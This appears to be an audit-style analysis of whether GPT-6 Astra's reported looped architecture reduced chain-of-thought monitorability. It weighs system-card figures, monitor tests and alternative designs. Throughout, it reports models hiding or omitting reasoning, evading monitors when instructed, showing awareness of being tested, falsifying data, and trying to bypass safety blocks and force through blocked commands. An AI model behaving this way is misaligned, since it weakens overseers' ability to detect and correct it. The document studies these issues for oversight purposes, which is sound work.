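OpenAI has confirmed that GPT-6 Astra is harder for humans to monitor, but it has not confirmed the model's design. Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI used recurrent depth in part of the model's architecture, and Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* treats this as established. But Davies and Bearman noted in October that OpenAI had not categorically confirmed it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called The Information's report "confused", according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026), but did not deny that the model had extra depth. An auditor can reasonably assume that Astra uses some recurrent depth, as long as they state in the finding that this is an assumption.

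The public doesn't know who chose the design, when, how many times data passes through the repeated layers, or what OpenAI compared it with. Press accounts differ on what OpenAI wanted from it. Kahn described it as a way to make the model more efficient, while TNW wrote that it was meant to improve the model's capabilities. If the aim was to save money, OpenAI could probably have reached the same performance by spending more.

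Digi24's *AI devine tot mai greu de supravegheat* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that Astra writes down its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that the company did not intend this. If so, the decline in written reasoning may have begun as a side effect. OpenAI knew about it by 3 September at the latest, because it described the decline in the card it published that day. An audit therefore has two decisions to examine: the choice of architecture, made at an unknown date, and the choice to release a model that OpenAI knew was harder to monitor.

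OpenAI probably has records of internal dissent. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers it dismissed around the start of October, wrote that he had been warning for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Mikita Balesni wrote that the three had been pushing internally for industry-wide commitments to preserve that ability. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with the researchers raising safety concerns. An auditor can ask for the warnings and the replies without judging why the three were dismissed.

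### How looping saves money or adds performance

Understanding AI gives the example of a looped model that runs its 100 layers twice. It might reason nearly as well as a 200-layer model while needing less memory, which makes it cheaper to run.

The saving depends on what the looped model replaces. A model that runs 100 layers twice does as many layer computations per token as a model with 200 separate layers, but stores half as many layers. It does twice as many computations per token as a model that runs 100 layers once, so on that comparison looping improves performance by using more computing.

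Looping can still cut the total if the model then writes less. Suppose the ordinary 100-layer model needs 1,000 tokens of reasoning for a task, which takes 100,000 layer computations. The looped version does 200 layer computations per token. If it needs only 400 tokens, the total is 80,000, a saving of 20%. The two designs break even at 500 tokens. All of the saving in this example comes from the model writing fewer reasoning tokens, which leaves a monitor less to read.

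OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of Astra's performance comes from looping. The card shows that Astra scored 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical use, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models also differ in their training. To find out what looping contributed, OpenAI would have to train the same model without it.

### How much monitorability fell

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI tested Astra and Sol with monitors that were given the chain of thought, the actions, or both. Monitors given only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, as did monitors given both, which is how OpenAI monitors Astra in use. Monitors given only the actions did better on Astra, although OpenAI found that some of this improvement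 came from flaws in the tests.

Most of the loss with the first kind of monitor came from short reasoning. Astra often wrote little or no reasoning, and left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer reasoning texts of equal length, the gap largely closed in three test environments but remained in two. One was a set of health questions to which the researchers added a patient's opinion. This changed Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason. In its final answers, however, Astra acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol did.

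When both models ran at medium effort, which is closer to what a monitor faces in practice, Astra wrote much less than Sol and was harder to monitor in almost every environment.

Astra also had far more control over its chain of thought. On CoT-Control, which gives models instructions about how to write their reasoning, GPT-5.5 Thinking obeyed only 1.7% of the time when its reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens. Sol obeyed 16.1% of the time at that length, and Astra 60.9%. When OpenAI asked a history question and told the models to think about anything else, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly, so it evidently didn't need the text to work out the answer.

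With its reasoning switched off, Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models. The card refers to evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) which suggest that the length of task it can complete without a chain of thought, measured by the time a person would need, may have grown about tenfold. Understanding AI quotes an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task this way were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. For example, if Fable succeeded on 20% of tasks (odds of 1 to 4), Astra would succeed on 68% (odds of 8.6 to 4).

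OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at avoiding monitors when told to, though a strict monitor that could see all of Astra's work still caught nearly every attempt in one sabotage test.

### Where Astra improved

Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes safer behaviour and weaker monitoring as the two sides of a seesaw. OpenAI makes a similar comparison in the card, where it argues that Astra's greater respect for safety restrictions makes it confident in the release despite the loss. The improvements are large:

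| Measure in OpenAI's system card | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severe misaligned actions flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Misaligned outcomes in simulated office work, with the default rules on asking permission | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Attempts to get round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attempts to repeat or force through a command that a safety model had blocked | 5% | 0% |
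| Attacks by hidden instructions that succeeded within 15 tries | 27.0% | 8.5% |

These figures can't make up for the loss in monitorability, because they measure how often the model misbehaves in tests, while monitorability determines whether anyone notices when it misbehaves elsewhere. They also depend partly on monitorability, since in the simulated coding tasks OpenAI identified misaligned actions by having a monitor judge the model's chain of thought, which had become less informative.

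Flags fell by 53% from Sol to Astra, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 70% from sampling error alone. If the monitor raised no false alarms and caught 90% of Sol's severe actions, Sol committed about 81. Astra would have committed as many only if the monitor caught just 42% of its severe actions. That would be a very steep drop in detection, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

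Astra's awareness of testing is a further reason for caution. In its reasoning, Astra voiced suspicion of a test in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, which had three days with a near-final version, found such remarks in 50.6% of samples at the highest effort. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo still concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given the model's awareness of testing and the short time available.

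OpenAI also doesn't suggest in the card that the improvements needed looping. It attributes them to changes in training data, alignment training and how it graded the model during reinforcement learning. Some of that training may have contributed to the loss of monitorability, since Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning. But that trade-off would come from the training, so it would not justify the architecture.

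### Pachocki's defence

In September Pachocki wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If this is right, Astra isn't one of the extreme designs that loop hundreds of times before writing a word. A model with 100 layers that repeats 30 of them once has a depth of 130, only 30% more than it would have without the repetition.

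Ordinary growth would have produced a similar figure. Redwood Research estimates that depth grows by a factor of about 1.22 a year, which implies a doubling over the three and a half years between GPT-4 and Astra (1.22³·⁵ ≈ 2.0). Astra may therefore be no deeper than an unlooped model of its generation, which would be a strong point in OpenAI's favour.

But this audit needs to compare Astra with the version OpenAI could have built without looping, not with GPT-4. Even a comparison with Sol is missing. If Sol counts as a present frontier model, its depth could be anywhere from half to twice GPT-4's. The same is true of Astra, so Astra could be anywhere from shallower than Sol to four times as deep. OpenAI could narrow this range by publishing the opaque serial depth of both models.

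A limit on depth also doesn't explain the measured loss of monitorability. If looping added little, something else made Astra harder to monitor, and the auditor has to ask whether OpenAI could have avoided that cause.

People who once agreed are now on different sides of the argument. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research signed the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues alongside Pachocki. Greenblatt later helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and according to Infobae, he thinks that work would have been much harder without chain-of-thought transcripts. He had needed the transcripts himself, so his view is evidence of what would be lost with a less readable model.

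Critics worry more about the next models than about Astra. Understanding AI describes their fear that if modest looping pays off, companies will loop more aggressively and the remaining reasoning will become sparser and vaguer. The three dismissed researchers wrote in an open letter that companies should not go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability while they still rely on it for safety. GPT-6.2 Astra was even harder to monitor in some tests, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, concluded from its system card in November that OpenAI seemed to have no plan to fix the problem.

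OpenAI had listed several lines of work in the September card, such as finding out whether future training could reverse the increase in control. It also promised not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned. The card doesn't state the limit, so an outsider can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra crossed it.

Another defence is that written reasoning was always too fragile to build safety on, so losing some of it early matters little. The 2025 paper called the opportunity fragile, and OpenAI wrote in the card that monitoring could eventually rely on a model's internal activity or on training models to confess. That fragility is a good reason to develop other methods, but the defence, much like the marginal-risk argument, excuses a loss because it would have happened anyway. Understanding AI points out that research into models' internal workings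 has so far produced few practical techniques for supervising them. Until it produces more, losing readable reasoning a year earlier means a year of weaker oversight.

### OpenAI's study of the causes

The most useful evidence on avoidability is *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, published on 10 November. Pachocki was one of its four senior advisers, and Korbak, who did his part before his dismissal, is also an author. Its contributors therefore include both the design's chief defender and one of OpenAI's critics.

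The researchers examined changes in OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to Inc. Russia. Their two proxies for monitorability were how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control its chain of thought. The first matters because a monitor can't read reasoning that the model never had to write. They then studied four factors. The last column below is an inference about what each result means for an audit.

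| Factor | Reported effect | Could OpenAI have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Models that predict text better can reason more without writing | Hardly, without giving up some of the capability |
| Architecture | Some changes let models reason more without writing | Yes, by choosing another design, at an unknown price |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the chain of thought | Possibly, by changing the training |
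| Model-generated data | Can increase control over the chain of thought | Possibly, by using less of it or filtering it |

In their summary, Wang and colleagues give the direction of these effects but not how much of Astra's decline each one explains, and an auditor can't turn "some architectural changes" into a percentage. The shares matter a great deal, because a different architecture would have preserved little monitorability if better text prediction accounts for nine tenths of the loss. If architecture accounts for half, OpenAI gave up a lot of monitorability for a design it might have done without.

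Still, the directions help to test OpenAI's September statement in the card that it was "quite confident" architectural changes had not caused the increase in Astra's control over its reasoning. The November findings fit this statement because they link control to reinforcement learning and model-generated data. The earlier scores fit it too. Control rose from 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking to 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, before recurrent depth was reportedly introduced, so something other than looping was already increasing it. In terms of odds, that rise was 11-fold, compared with eightfold from Sol to Astra.

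But the architecture may still have contributed to the rest of the loss. In tests where nobody encouraged Astra to hide anything, its monitorability fell mainly because it wrote shorter and less informative reasoning, and OpenAI noted that it seemed to have less need to write. Architecture and pretraining both affect how much a model can do without writing. The two parts of the loss may also be connected, since OpenAI found that control and unwritten reasoning rose together.

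Some of the decline probably came with greater capability. Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up. Davies and Bearman note that Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models, and that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. But some critics think Astra's drop is too large for capability to explain fully. Auditors can't settle this by comparing Astra with other companies' models without details of those models' architecture.

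Inc. Russia adds a motive, saving on computing, that isn't one of the four factors but could work through any of them. A developer might loop layers because memory is expensive, or train a model to be brief because long reasoning is expensive. The title of a 2026 paper by Bryce Little, *Length penalties make chain-of-thought less monitorable*, states the danger of training for brevity. OpenAI says it is fairly confident it did not directly grade the content of Astra's reasoning to any significant degree. A penalty on length might not count as such grading, so an auditor should ask about it separately.

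The researchers acknowledge that both stand-ins are imperfect. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests greater control did not worsen monitoring, so a design could score badly on a stand-in but remain easy to monitor, or the reverse. The auditor should use the study to decide which designs to test and then measure detection directly.

### The alternatives

| Alternative | Likely price | Who could have tested it before release |
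|---|---|---|
| A larger ordinary model | More memory and training | OpenAI |
| A smaller model that reasons for longer | More computing per task, slower answers | OpenAI |
| Astra with longer reasoning | More computing per task, slower answers | OpenAI; evaluators with access to the chain of thought |
| Less looping, or none | Lower performance or higher running cost | OpenAI; outsiders on small models only |
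| Different training or training data | Unknown | OpenAI; outsiders on small models only |
| Delay or a narrower release | Lost revenue | OpenAI |
| Other monitors | Computing and staff time | OpenAI; the AISI in part |

A larger ordinary model, the obvious substitute for a looped one, would probably be no easier to monitor. A model with 200 separate layers can do as much hidden step-by-step work as one that runs 100 layers twice. If the larger model also predicts text better, the November study suggests that it will need to write even less. It might be easier to monitor if OpenAI made the layers wider instead of adding more, but it would still be expensive.

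The evidence favours replacing a larger model with a smaller one that reasons for longer, which OpenAI tested in its 2025 study of the monitorability tax. The models in that study were much less capable than Astra, so the result may not apply to Astra. OpenAI was well placed to check because it had other models of the same generation, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it added to Astra's system card on 22 September. If either is smaller than Astra, OpenAI could run it at high effort until it matches Astra at low effort, then compare how much a monitor misses with each model.

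OpenAI could also have made Astra itself reason for longer. In OpenAI's own tests, the monitor that read only the chain of thought recovered most of its lost performance when Astra wrote more, so a higher minimum effort would probably have restored some protection without changing the architecture. It would not have restored all of it, because two environments still showed a loss at longer lengths, and the monitor that saw everything did worse on Astra even at the longest lengths. OpenAI hasn't published the extra cost of running Astra this way, and users would have had to wait longer for answers.

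Only OpenAI could have tested Astra with less looping. It could have trained small versions with one, two and three passes, then measured each version's capability and how many of its bad actions went undetected. The result might not have held at full scale, but it would have shown the direction of the effect before the main training run. Outside researchers address this question in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, but it appeared in October 2026, too late to influence the design.

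The same is true of *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), a paper on training models after pretraining to be easier to monitor. OpenAI can't fairly be faulted for not using a method from October, but the idea was not new. Xiong and colleagues had already found that the choice of training data could make small models more monitorable, and OpenAI wrote in the card that it was investigating training that encourages monitorability without teaching models to hide things. An auditor should ask when that work began and what it had found before Astra's release.

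OpenAI could have delayed the release for at least a short time. It had already paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident in July, and after releasing Astra it withheld the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. But a few weeks would have helped only if OpenAI had a fix ready, and it was still looking for the cause of the drop in monitorability when it released the model. A delay long enough to retrain Astra would have cost far more. A narrower release was easier. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the first customers were a selected group. OpenAI could have kept the model within that group, or kept it away from long unsupervised tasks, until it understood the drop better.

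OpenAI did adopt other monitors. It extended misalignment monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, including by customers, which it said took significant computing power. By October its system also included probes of the model's internal activity, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The auditor should credit OpenAI for this. But wider monitoring doesn't make each case of misalignment easier to detect, and OpenAI could have used the same monitors on a more readable model.

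A later test by Britain's AISI shows why an auditor has to measure the combination. GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The extra text seems to have led the monitor to dismiss violations it would otherwise have caught, but OpenAI's card does not give the number of records or explain the result.

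The AISI warned that models from the same family may have the same blind spots. A monitor built on another company's model would be a natural remedy, but OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models. The institute said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. OpenAI may have wanted to protect its reasoning data from competitors, but the restriction also gave it control over whether anyone else could test a monitor from another company.

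### Whether competition required it

Competition does little to justify the design so far. To argue that it does, OpenAI would have to name a rival that was about to release an equally capable model no easier to monitor, and show that looping was needed to keep up. Pachocki has argued nearly the opposite. TNW reports that he warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored. Three days after the launch, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination, and in November Pachocki proposed common limits on development.

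These statements count in OpenAI's favour, but they came after it had built Astra. Balesni's account suggests that staff had argued for a joint commitment earlier. An auditor should find out when staff first proposed one, who answered, and whether OpenAI approached any other developer before settling on the architecture.

### The verdict

The verdict on the architecture is "not shown". The public evidence shows that monitorability fell substantially and that architecture can probably contribute to such a loss. It doesn't show how much looping contributed in Astra's case, what OpenAI gained from looping, or how any rejected design performed. It therefore doesn't justify an auditor calling the trade-off avoidable or OpenAI calling it necessary.

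Part of the loss looks avoidable, with some tradeoff, because Astra was easier to monitor when it reasoned for longer. The evidence is moderate because it comes from OpenAI's own tests of the actual model but covers a limited set of environments, and the size of the tradeoff is unknown. The evidence also concerns how OpenAI runs Astra, so it would hold whether or not the model is looped.

OpenAI knew about the loss when it chose to release Astra. It could have waited or released the model more narrowly. Its stated reasons for going ahead concern whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and they don't show that the loss was needed.

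The following documents could change the verdict on the architecture:

| Document | Would suggest "avoidable" if | Would suggest "necessary" if |
|---|---|---|
| Dated trials of looped and ordinary versions | An ordinary version scored nearly as well and was easier to monitor | Every ordinary version scored much lower or was equally hard to monitor |
| Size of each effect in the November study | Architecture explains much of the decline | Better text prediction explains nearly all of it |
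| Opaque serial depth of Astra, Sol and rejected designs | Astra is much deeper than a rejected design with similar scores | All the designs with similar scores are about as deep |
| Proposals and budget requests for looping | The stated aim was to save money | The stated aim was performance that no budget could otherwise provide |
| Warnings from Korbak, Balesni and others, with the replies | Someone proposed a workable safer design and was refused | OpenAI tested the proposals and they failed |

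The dated trials would be the most informative evidence, and OpenAI probably has some. A company is unlikely to put a new architecture into its most expensive model without trying it at small scale first, and Wang and colleagues could hardly have linked architectural changes to unwritten reasoning without comparing designs. If those trials recorded only capability, OpenAI could still run its monitorability tests on any trial models it kept, at a small fraction of the cost of training Astra again.
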